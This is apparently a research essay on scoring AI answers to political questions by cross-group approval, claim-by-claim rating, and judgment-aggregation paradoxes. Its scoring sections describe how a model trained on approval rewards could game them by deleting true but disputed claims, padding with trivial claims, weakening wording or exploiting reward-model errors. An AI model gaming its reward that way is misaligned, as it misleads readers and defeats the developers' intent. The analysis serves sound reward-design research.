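Other researchers would change the scoring instead of the notes. The current model adjusts for raters' ideology but otherwise gives them equal influence. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose adding a measure of each rater's quality, partly to make manipulation harder. This could help against organised downvoting, but less so when a large group of usually careful raters sincerely rejects a particular fact.

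Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that the model should represent trust in institutions as well as politics. X would then have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides or only one. It would display even fewer notes about vaccines if it required both, and more if it required only one, including some that people who distrust health agencies had rejected.

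## Rating AI answers as a whole and claim by claim

Researchers can collect one rating for an AI model's whole answer to a political question, as X does for each note, or they can split the answer into claims and ask people on both sides about each one. They have tried whole-answer rating with thousands of people. Claim-by-claim rating exists mostly as separate parts that researchers built for fact-checking.

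### Looking for an answer that both sides approve

Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and a $15 minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions, some neutral and some angry, nearly all from Reddit posts. They collected eight answers to each question, for a total of 1,600 answers of up to about 150 words each. For each question, Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama each wrote one answer with almost no instructions. GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a two-sided answer with a paragraph of equal length for each side.

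The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues and read one AI answer about each. Without knowing which model had written the answer, they rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to numbers, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", and averaged them for each side. They defined the sides separately for each issue, so a person could be on the liberal side about unions and the conservative side about guns. Most participants mixed their positions in this way, which a single left-right division would have hidden.

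Stray and colleagues call an answer politically neutral if it achieves *maximum equal approval*. Such an answer must lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. Among answers on the frontier, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. The table gives average scores for all 20 issues, and the last column shows how often each kind of answer was the neutral one.

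| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Neutral answer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 issues |
| Claude | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Conservative (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Liberal (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The two sides liked Grok's answers almost equally, but both liked the two-sided answers more, so equal approval is not enough. A refusal would probably fail for the same reason. On every issue, at least one of the eight kinds of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech reached 0.70 with both.

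These scores are average ratings, with "agree" counted as 0.75 and "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, so they don't show what percentage of people agreed. A group would score 0.68 if 72% of its members agreed and the rest were neutral. It would get the same score if 40% strongly agreed, 56% were neutral and 4% strongly disagreed, even though most of the group would not have approved. The averages therefore suggest agreement across groups but don't establish it.

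### What the two-sided answers left out

Conservatives and liberals each scored the two-sided answers only slightly lower (by 0.06) than their own side's answers. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute the large drops to participants who disliked seeing the other side in the answer at all. One participant, commenting on an answer about school vouchers, wrote that there were no two sides to consider.

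To produce these answers, GPT wrote about 150 words for each side, then condensed both into a single text of at most 150 words, including an opening and a closing. Each side's case therefore lost more than half its length, which made some loss of content unavoidable. Stray and colleagues did not track which claims were dropped.

In their comments, 66% of participants who liked a two-sided answer praised its balance, compared with 29% of those who liked a model's ordinary answer. Fewer praised its evidence (3% versus 10%) or its explanation of real-world effects (16% versus 25%). The two-sided answers may have contained less evidence, or their balance may have been the most obvious thing to mention.

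Only 4% of ratings of the two-sided answers were low enough for the researchers to count as dislikes. In this group, 45% complained of oversimplification, 18% of generic or canned content and 10% of false balance. People who disliked the ordinary answers made the last two complaints slightly less often (15% and 6%). Still, fewer than one reader in 100 disliked a two-sided answer and called it generic (0.04 × 0.18 = 0.7%).

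This is reassuring about how the answers read, but readers cannot object to the omission of a claim they have never heard of. Someone who doesn't know that economists disagree about job losses would not notice if an answer on the minimum wage left out that disagreement. It is therefore much easier to detect empty-sounding text from approval ratings than to detect a deleted claim.

### Would equal approval favour accurate answers?

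The study deliberately asked about values, such as taxing carbon emissions, and not about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues still suggest that maximum equal approval would push models towards factual accuracy, because people would object to misleading arguments from the other side. A model could then raise its score by replacing a misleading argument with a sound one. They have not tested this and leave it to future research.

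Their suggestion is plausible when one side makes a false claim and the other recognises it as false. But people can object to an unwelcome truth. Contributors on X kept accurate notes about the Los Angeles election hidden, and a model trained for equal approval could learn to leave out the vote count. As on Polis, neither side would challenge a falsehood that both believe.

Ratings of a whole answer may also be a poor measure of what people think of its accuracy, because people may mostly report whether they like it. Participants rated each answer on approval, fairness, bias, how well it summarised the issue and whether it included their view. Those who gave a high rating on one of these usually did so on the others. Stray and colleagues cite older studies of news in which readers' judgments of accuracy, honesty and completeness were also correlated.

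People asked about one claim at least know what they are judging. Rating claims separately would also show which one caused the disagreement, unlike rating the whole answer. It will not remove partisanship, since the parties disagree even about the single claim that minimum-wage increases reduce the number of jobs.

### From an answer to separate claims

Claim-by-claim rating would work like this:

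1. A language model splits the answer into atomic statements.
2. The model adds any context that a reader needs to understand each statement alone.
3. Members of both groups judge every statement, with "false" and "don't know" as separate choices.
4. Software combines their judgments into a score for the answer.

The step of splitting a text into claims comes from FActScore, a 2023 measure of the accuracy of AI-written biographies. Fact-checking systems now commonly split texts this way and compare each claim with evidence. A system that looked for agreement between opposed groups would replace that comparison with votes on each claim.

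The result depends on how well the claims are extracted, because a bad extractor makes people vote on claims that aren't in the answer. Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft Research describe three measures of extraction quality in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They used these measures to evaluate their own system, Claimify, and several others on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot.

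*Entailment* means that if the original text is true, the claims must be true as well. Microsoft's blog post about its Claimify system gives the example of a sentence that calls cars and trucks together the largest source of greenhouse gases from transport. A poor extractor would produce one claim that cars are the largest source and another that trucks are, which cannot both be true. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, 99.0% of Claimify's claims passed this test. The other three systems scored between 89.1% and 99.2%.

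*Coverage* means that the claims include everything in the text that can be checked against evidence and leave out everything else. Claimify captured 87.6% of the checkable information. VeriScore, which had the highest entailment score, captured only 56.1%. An extractor can therefore score well on entailment while dropping much of the text, just as an answer can win approval by saying little. Even Claimify missed about one checkable detail in eight, and people would not be able to vote on the missing details.

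The *context* measure tests whether information missing from a claim would change a fact-checker's verdict. Suppose a text says the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers against members that failed to meet their obligations. If an extractor keeps only "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", a checker will find plenty of evidence that the organisation opposes trade barriers and may call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. In one of their two tests, the two verdicts conflicted for 11.5% of Claimify's claims.

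Votes would also be sensitive to whether a claim's source is missing. In one of Microsoft's examples, an extractor takes a sentence reporting that the UN found contaminated water had made people ill, and keeps only the claim that the water had made people ill. Someone who distrusts the UN could accept that it reported this finding but doubt that the finding is true. The two versions could therefore get quite different votes, even though a fact-checker might treat them alike.

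Claimify would need changes before anyone used it on political answers. It deliberately removes opinions and recommendations, so groups would never vote on a sentence such as "Congress should raise the minimum wage". It also discards sentences that remain ambiguous in context, up to 5.4% of the total depending on the model. Ambiguous sentences did not win extra support in the Polis and Habermas Machine data, but readers should still know that an answer contains them. The software could label these sentences and ask for a clearer version.

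An extractor might also soften the claims. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models passages about German and Dutch parties' positions and asked the models to describe those positions to a voter. AI judges checked, among other things, whether each description had toned down the party's language. This was a recurring weakness, and it became more common when the researchers replaced a party's real position with that of a party at the opposite end of the spectrum. The models were answering questions rather than extracting claims, and a clear instruction to preserve the wording might help. But if a model softens a claim before the vote, both groups may approve something the answer did not say.

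Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure whether the claims were atomic, because splitting has no clear stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly contains two claims, but an extractor could also produce "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". Such extra claims are mainly a nuisance in fact-checking. They would matter more in a vote, because almost everyone would approve "California exists", which would raise the answer's average score.

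### Turning the ratings into one score

The choice of formula can determine whether a model learns to keep or delete a true but disputed claim. In the invented example below, an AI answer about a $15 minimum wage makes four true claims. Each figure is the approval rate in whichever group approves less.

| Claim (invented figures) | Lower group's approval |
|---|---|
| The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009. | 0.90 |
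| Some states have a higher minimum wage than the federal one. | 0.85 |
| A $15 minimum would raise the earnings of most low-wage workers. | 0.80 |
| Many studies have found that minimum-wage increases cause large job losses. | 0.40 |

The model could delete the last claim, or add ten trivial ones that 95% of each group would approve, such as "A dollar is worth 100 cents". The next table shows how four formulas would score each version.

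| Formula (invented example) | Original answer | Last claim deleted | Ten trivial claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Lowest approval of any claim | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 2.95 | 2.55 | 12.45 |
| Mean over a fixed list of these four claims | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The mean rises from 0.74 to 0.85 when the model drops the claim about job losses, so a developer who used the mean as a reward would train the model to omit the main argument against the policy. Adding trivial claims also raises the mean, as can splitting one claim into several. If the extractor turned the claim about $7.25 into three claims with 90% approval each, the mean would rise from 0.74 to 0.79 without any change to the answer.

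With the sum, keeping the disputed claim adds 0.40 to the score. But every claim that anyone approves adds something, and the ten trivial claims together add more than three times the original answer's score. Subtracting a fixed amount for each claim would not solve this, because the trivial claims have the highest approval. A deduction large enough to cancel them out would more than cancel out every useful claim.

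The last formula uses a list of required claims. A missing claim scores zero and claims not on the list don't count, so deletion now lowers the model's score by 0.10 and padding doesn't raise it. The model can still improve its score by finding wording that more people accept. For instance, it might write that the Congressional Budget Office reports these studies, which could reassure some doubters without weakening the claim.

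The model could also exploit the scoring by weakening the claim. Suppose it changed "cause large job losses" to "may affect employment", and 85% of the less favourable group approved the new version. If the software still counted this as the required claim, the answer's score would rise from 0.74 to 0.85, as it did under the mean when the model deleted the claim. The list must therefore specify how strong each claim should be, and somebody has to check that the claims in the answer are that strong.

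The largest drawback is that somebody also has to write the list. Supporters of a higher minimum wage might leave out job losses, and opponents might leave out the studies that found none. The groups would then argue over the list instead of the answer. This could still be an improvement, because they would be arguing openly about what a reader needs to know, but the formula would not have removed the disagreement. The formula also would not show whether claims that are true separately mislead when read together.

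### Making sure that an answer says enough

A list of required claims is a strict way to make answers informative. Developers who train models to be accurate have tried several looser ways. They score claims against evidence instead of votes, but their scoring creates the same incentives to delete claims and pad answers.

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* includes the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. An answer whose claims are all supported by evidence scores 1/2 on this term if it makes one claim, 4/5 if it makes four, and 20/21, or about 0.95, if it makes 20. Among fully supported answers, those with more claims score higher.

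In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained a model with this method, and 36% of its biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. They used about a tenth of the original training, so their results may not reflect the full method. Standard accuracy tests also give credit for irrelevant facts. When they stopped counting those facts, the share of correct claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the methods that wrote long answers. Almost none of the five training methods they compared gave a significant improvement over the untrained model.

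Rewarding relevance as well seems to help. When *Learning to Reason for Factuality* added a reward for relevance, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons, and accuracy was 23.1 points higher than before training. With a heavy extra reward for detail, the model made 88% more claims than the original but won only 45.7% of comparisons. A requirement based only on the number of claims can therefore make an answer worse.

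*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* describes two other attempts. One rewarded the model when an AI judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this did not increase the number of claims much. The other compared the number of claims in the two answers and stopped increasing the reward once the new answer had as many as the old one. This made the answers longer, but the researchers concluded that neither method fully resolved the conflict between accuracy and detail.

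Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) carried out the closest published training for political balance. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, they aimed to make a model treat comparable left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. They warn that a model rewarded only for balance would learn to hedge or refuse, while one rewarded only for helpfulness would adopt whatever view the user asked for. On some of the training questions, an AI judge scored each answer for balance and for helpfulness, and the reward was the two scores multiplied together.

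In an invented example, a hedging answer scores 1.0 for balance and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a more direct answer scores 0.5 and 0.6. The hedging answer wins by 1.2 to 1.1 if the scores are added, but the direct answer wins by 0.3 to 0.2 if they are multiplied.

Phan and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. When a different AI judge evaluated it, its score for balanced treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Training for balance apparently doesn't have to make answers evasive if the reward also measures helpfulness. But no people from opposing sides rated the answers. The judge also gave the highest score for balance to an answer midway between a left-wing and a right-wing example, and on a factual question the truth may not lie midway.

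*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method closer to a fixed list of required claims. Its developers prepare a checklist of facts for each question before training, so a model cannot shorten the checklist by leaving something out of its answer. They also penalise excessive length. A developer could compile a checklist for a biography from a reference work, but on a disputed policy, the choice of facts is part of the dispute.

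### Comparing an answer with each group's own claims

One way to avoid relying on a single author for the list is to collect the claims each group makes for itself. American federal agencies already do something like this, because they must invite public comments on most new regulations. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million of these comments and used language models to extract 13.6 million claims. They then asked several AI models to comment on proposals from 558 regulatory proceedings and compared the models' claims with those of companies, labour unions, advocacy groups and others.

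Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims, depending on the model, matched one that a person had made about the same proposal. The models commented on nearly every provision, whereas people concentrated on a few. Without special prompting, the models also made only 27% to 40% of the claims found in the human comments.

The omissions were uneven, with safety the subject of about three-quarters of the unions' claims but 6% of the models'. The models also rarely opposed proposals outright. GPT-5-mini opposed a proposal in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% of people's, and suggested modifying it in 85.9%, compared with 43.8%. Nobody had asked the models to find common ground, so some of the moderation that one might blame on training a model to seek approval could already be present before that training.

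Spangher and colleagues also measured how often the models' points agreed with those of different groups. When a model and a person made points about the same thing, an AI judge decided whether they agreed. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with unions in 26% of these cases and with government commenters in 47%. GPT-5's rates were much closer together, at 61% for unions and 68% for industry. Other human commenters also tended to disagree with unions, so part of the gap reflects how unpopular the unions' positions were. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and current models may behave differently.

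Telling a model to write as, for example, a union or a company increased its coverage of human claims by 12 to 27 percentage points, mostly because it wrote three to six times as many claims. Rewarding coverage alone would therefore encourage padding, as the sum does in the minimum-wage example.

This method can reveal deletion and skewed selection that approval ratings miss. If unions keep raising a danger to workers and a model's summary never mentions it, the comparison will show the omission even if every reader likes the summary. But it doesn't measure agreement between groups, because Spangher and colleagues matched claims with an AI judge and no group voted on another group's claims. Companies might accept many of the unions' points about safety without having a reason to write them down.

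The two methods would work well together. An organiser could take the claims that each group raises most often, check them, and require an answer to mention the ones that the evidence supports. Both groups could then rate the wording of each claim. A claim that one group rejects would stay in the answer, with its low approval shown.

### Tracking which claims survive a discussion

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, developed a way to follow single claims through a conversation. Five GPT-4o-mini agents with different personalities discussed 40 short news items. The researchers split every statement into atomic claims and recorded which ones the agents shared, which were new and which disappeared.

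They compared several formats, including versions of the Delphi method, which the smartphone researchers had used with human experts. The table shows the results for two formats, each with and without extra rules about what the agents should contribute. In Brainwriting, agents pass ideas along separate chains instead of repeatedly pooling them. Convergence is higher when agents make the same claims and take the same view of them.

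| Format | Convergence | Distinct claims | Original news retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, basic | 0.50 | 10.9 | 0.75 |
| Delphi, with extra rules | 0.28 | 14.9 | 0.63 |
| Brainwriting, basic | 0.30 | 14.3 | 0.75 |
| Brainwriting, with extra rules | 0.17 | 18.2 | 0.69 |

Discussions that converged more contained fewer distinct claims, with an average correlation of about −0.8. Much of this correlation follows from how distinct claims are counted, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that agreement sacrifices content. If five agents make four claims each, they produce 20 distinct claims when nothing overlaps and only four when they all say the same thing. The number would fall even if the agents had all recognised the four most important facts.

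The last column shows that the basic Delphi discussions kept more of the original news than those with extra rules, even though they converged more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when agents have limited space, new details and distinctive views can push out facts the agents started with. Anyone counting distinct claims therefore also needs to measure whether the important ones survived.

The agents did not belong to opposed groups and did not have to approve anything, so the experiment cannot show what a political compromise would lose. The method could be more useful than these results. Researchers could apply it to the Habermas Machine by listing every claim in the participants' opinions and recording whether the final statement kept, weakened or dropped it. This would measure lost content across hundreds of groups, instead of in one example about speed limits.

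### Training on claim-by-claim approval

No developer appears to have published a model trained on cross-group approval of single claims. Phan and colleagues used AI judges to rate whole answers, and X's note-writing system learns from ratings of whole notes. The idea that claim-by-claim training would preserve more content is therefore untested, as is the fear that it would teach a model to delete whatever one side dislikes.

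One obstacle to rating answers claim by claim is the number of human judgments it requires. Stray and colleagues collected 29,736 evaluations of whole answers, about 19 for each of roughly 1,600 answers. If every answer contained ten claims, collecting as many ratings for each claim would take almost 300,000 judgments, and reinforcement learning can require a model to write far more answers than that study used. A developer would probably have to train a reward model to predict the votes, and the writing model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

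A useful experiment could be much smaller. Researchers could train one copy of a model on approval of whole answers and another on approval of separate claims, with the same requirement to be informative. They could then test both on questions for which they had already listed important, well-supported claims, including some that one side rejects. Counting how many of those claims each copy deleted or weakened would test the hypothesis directly.

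## Putting agreed statements back together

People who read the results of a statement-by-statement vote will naturally combine them. If the statements have little to do with one another, as a critic of Polis complained, there is not much to combine. Combining related statements causes more trouble, because each may have majority support even though few people accept them all, and the approved statements may even contradict one another.

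### Majorities for each part but not for the whole

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells their example of three judges in a contract dispute. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
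|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent, because the majority for p and the majority for q are made up of different judges. Judges 1 and 3 accept p, judges 2 and 3 accept q, and only judge 3 accepts both.

Legal scholars call the court's problem the *doctrinal paradox*, because two reasonable ways of deciding the case give opposite results. List and Pettit's *discursive dilemma* is the more general problem that majority votes on connected statements can produce an inconsistent set. Mongin (2012) argues that the two should be kept distinct in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*.

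A majority can accept every statement in an argument even though everyone rejects the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker says no to a different question and therefore opposes the purchase, but each question still gets two yes votes out of three. Someone who saw only those three results would think that the workers wanted the guard.

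Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it meets three conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives everyone equal weight.
- It treats every statement in the same way.

"Complete" means that, for every statement, the group accepts either the statement or its denial. Cross-group voting gives up completeness, since a claim and its denial can both fail to get cross-group agreement, as with the claim about jobs in the minimum-wage example. But the accepted statements can still be inconsistent. If each of two opposed groups split like the three judges, then p, q and "p and q are not both true" would all have cross-group agreement.

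Nobody seems to know how often this happens in real consultations. Christian List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, shows that it becomes almost certain in a large group if each person independently has between a 50% and a 71% chance of accepting each of two statements. At 60%, for example, both statements pass, but only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of people accept both. Real opinions are rarely independent, and if people who accept one statement also tend to accept the other, the gap between support for each statement and support for both is smaller.

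### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

The defendant is liable if the court votes on p and q and works out the verdict from the results, but wins if the court votes only on liability. List compares how well these two procedures find the truth, and which one does better depends on which questions people are good at judging.

Suppose p and q are both true, and each judge has a 65% chance of being right about p and, independently, a 65% chance of being right about q. The chance that a judge accepts both is 0.65², or about 42%. In a large group of such judges, the majority would almost certainly be right in separate votes on p and q, but wrong in a vote on liability. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and the members' errors are independent.

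Sometimes the conclusion is easier to judge than the reasons. List imagines the board of a space agency deciding whether a shuttle is safe. In a version with invented numbers, one of three parts is faulty, and 60% of the experts correctly sense that something is wrong. They can't tell which part it is, so 20% of all the experts blame each one. If the experts voted on whether the shuttle was safe, a majority would stop the launch. But if they voted on each part separately, they would clear all three by 80% to 20%, and the shuttle would fly.

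In a political dispute, people can probably judge when the minimum wage last rose better than they can judge its overall effect, which favours voting on each statement separately. But members of a party often hear the same arguments and make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent. The theorem then gives little reason to trust a large majority on either kind of question.

People can also vote strategically. List's example is a university committee that will give a lecturer tenure only if she is excellent at both teaching and research. A member who admires her teaching but not her research can block her by voting against her on teaching as well. If every member cares only about the outcome and votes this way, separate votes on the reasons lead to the same decision as a single vote on tenure.

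Splitting an overall conclusion into factual statements therefore works only if people care whether each statement is true, or can't see which side it helps. In Berlin, delegates could easily see which side the emissions figures helped.

### Why higher thresholds help only partly

An organiser might hope to avoid these problems by requiring more than a bare majority. In the invented example below, five experts judge whether four factories obey an emissions limit.

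| Statement (invented example) | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A obeys the limit. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Factory B obeys the limit. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Factory C obeys the limit. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Factory D obeys the limit. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 80% |
| At least one of the four factories breaks the limit. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 80% |

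Each expert is consistent and each statement has 80% approval, but no expert accepts all five statements, and the statements cannot all be true. If each column represented a fifth of each of two opposed groups, all five statements would have 80% approval in both groups.

If each of *k* statements has an approval rate of *a*, the share of people who accept all of them is at least

1 − *k*(1 − *a*)

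If each of five statements has 80% approval, the smallest possible share of people who accept all five is zero. With 95% approval, this minimum rises to 75%, but for 20 statements with 95% approval it is zero again. When the minimum is above zero, at least one person accepts every statement, so the statements are consistent with each other if that person's views are consistent.

The smartphone researchers published 26 statements, each with at least 92% approval. These approval rates do not guarantee that any single expert accepted all 26. A guarantee would require approval above 25/26, or about 96.2%, on every statement. Many experts probably did accept all 26, because someone who rejects one statement is likely to reject others too.

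An organiser who has each person's votes can count the overlap directly, but on Polis few people vote on the same statements. Participants in the Uber consultation voted on about 27 of 196 statements on average. If the software had chosen those statements at random, only about 33 of the 1,737 participants would have voted on both statements in a given pair, and only four or five would have voted on all three in a given set of three.

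Requiring unanimity on every statement keeps the approved set consistent, because each participant accepts everything in it. But as List points out, it also leaves the group without a position on many questions, and in the factory example no statement would pass. The IPCC's rule is close to unanimity, but governments sometimes let through a sentence they do not believe, so even there consistency is less certain than it appears.

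### Simulations of diverse and polarised groups

*Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups* (Kopecky and Betz, 2024) uses computer simulations to study which groups are most likely to contradict themselves. In each simulated group, 51 members each accepted or rejected every one of 20 statements connected by arguments. No member accepted an argument's premises while rejecting its conclusion. The group then decided each statement by simple majority, and the program checked whether the results were consistent with the same arguments.

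The researchers measured diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen members hold different types of view. Polarisation is highest when a group consists of two camps that are each in complete internal agreement but disagree with each other about everything. For each measure, the table shows how often the majority's views were consistent in more than 10,000 simulated groups.

| Level (0 = lowest, 1 = highest) | Consistent, by diversity | Consistent, by polarisation |
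|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

In a highly polarised group, the larger camp wins most of the votes, and the results are usually consistent because its members' views are. In a diverse group, different people make up the majority on different statements, as in the court. Giving the groups more arguments to respect did not reliably reduce contradictions, and it made them more common in the most diverse groups.

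The result for polarised groups doesn't require the two sides to agree on anything. If 26 people disagree with the other 25 about everything, a simple majority vote gives a consistent answer only by overruling the 25 every time, and a vote that needed support from both camps would approve nothing.

Cross-group voting offers some protection that the simulations did not test. A statement passes only if most members of both groups accept it, so if either group's majority views are consistent with one another, the approved statements are too. A contradiction is possible only if both groups are divided internally. Such division is quite likely in the United States, where most people in Stray and colleagues' study held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions.

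### True statements that mislead together

A careful reader can spot a contradiction more easily than a misleading set of true, consistent statements, because the problem with the set may be what it leaves out.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much Facebook posts had discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that they first ran randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, then accounted for how many people had seen each one.

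According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The flagged links were more persuasive to people who saw them, but they received only 0.3% of the views.

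One unflagged *Chicago Tribune* headline had 54.9 million views. It reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that a government agency was investigating. Supporters and opponents of vaccination could have approved both statements. But the headline omitted the fact that the cause of death was still unknown, and most people on social media never open the article.

The 46-fold difference is between unflagged and flagged stories, not true and false ones, because fact-checkers may have missed errors in some unflagged stories. The researchers also predicted whether people intended to get vaccinated, but did not observe who did. Still, the study shows that checking for falsehoods can miss most of the material that discourages vaccination.

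Leaving out a single number can mislead readers. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen on the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 presidential election, which reported that discarded military ballots were mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline did not mention that there were only nine ballots.

The order of statements can mislead too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a language model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The rewritten version puts the evening with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

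They then tested whether automatic checkers scored the true summaries higher than the rearranged ones. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, scored 50.5. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2 when it compared the whole text with the original story. Current models would probably do much better with the whole text, but a better model would not fix a method that ignores the order of events. Zheng and colleagues improved claim-level checking by adding a test of event order.

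Language models can also draw false connections themselves. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that models often accept a conclusion that truthful posts suggest but do not establish. For example, one model was shown posts saying that a police officer was present when an attack began and that he later died, and it concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models accepted such conclusions more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took a majority vote among several copies of a model, so the copies' agreement was not independent evidence.

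If an organiser asks a model to turn approved statements into a readable summary, the model may add a "because" or a "therefore" that nobody approved. People do this too, as Haidt and Rausch did when they joined two of the smartphone panel's conclusions. Participants could vote on the connection as a separate statement. Hu and colleagues found that models' decisions improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points when a second program checked whether any single post directly supported the conclusion and gave them the result.

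Omissions are harder to fix by voting, because the side that a missing fact hurts may well reject it.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

In the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view, people with different principles can often agree on a decision more easily than on the reasons for it, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argues that judges who disagree about fundamental principles settle on the result of a particular case and a fairly narrow explanation for it. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. He sees this as a source of social stability and a way for people to show one another respect.

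List gives an example in which three legislators consider whether to protect a natural habitat. Any one of three reasons would be enough.

| | Scientific reason | Religious reason | Economic reason | Protect the habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Legislator 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legislator 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The legislators unanimously support a specific policy, but they would seem to agree on nothing if an organiser asked only about their reasons. Insisting on a shared reason could destroy their agreement on the policy. An atheist who would otherwise have voted for the law might object if it declared the habitat part of God's creation.

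This is a strong argument against asking people only about facts, but a weaker one against voting on short statements in general, because people could also use Polis to vote on a short statement like "The government should protect the habitat." vTaiwan's participants agreed on a statement of this kind when they demanded that Uber insure its passengers.

Sunstein's theory doesn't support vague verdicts either. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". Abstract agreement is useful, especially when writing a constitution, but it can hide large disagreements about particular cases (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004), as happened with "fair regulation" in the Uber consultation.

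People who agree on a specific point for different reasons may disagree about the next decision. Once the habitat is a national park, the legislator who wanted tourists may ask for a visitor centre, while the one who considers the place sacred may want to keep people out.

### When to expect each pattern

Whether people agree more on the reasons or on the conclusion depends largely on whether the conclusion needs all of its reasons or only one. Suppose there are three reasons and people judge each one independently. If the conclusion needs all three, and 70% of people accept each reason, only 0.7³ ≈ 34% will accept the conclusion, so asking about the reasons reveals more agreement. If any one reason is enough, and only 30% accept each, 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% will accept the conclusion, so asking about the conclusion reveals more agreement.

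Many policies are closer to the second case. An economist could support a $9 minimum wage because she expects no job losses, or because she expects some and thinks higher pay is worth the losses. This may be why the Clark Center's economists agreed more about whether the increase was desirable than about its effect on jobs.

However, asking about the outcome can't reveal any agreement between the groups if the organiser has grouped people by their positions on it, as in the minimum-wage example.

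An organiser usually can't tell in advance how people's reasons fit together, so it makes sense to put specific proposals and the claims behind them to the same vote. If the proposal to protect the habitat passed and every reason for it failed, the organiser could report both results without claiming that the legislators agreed on why.
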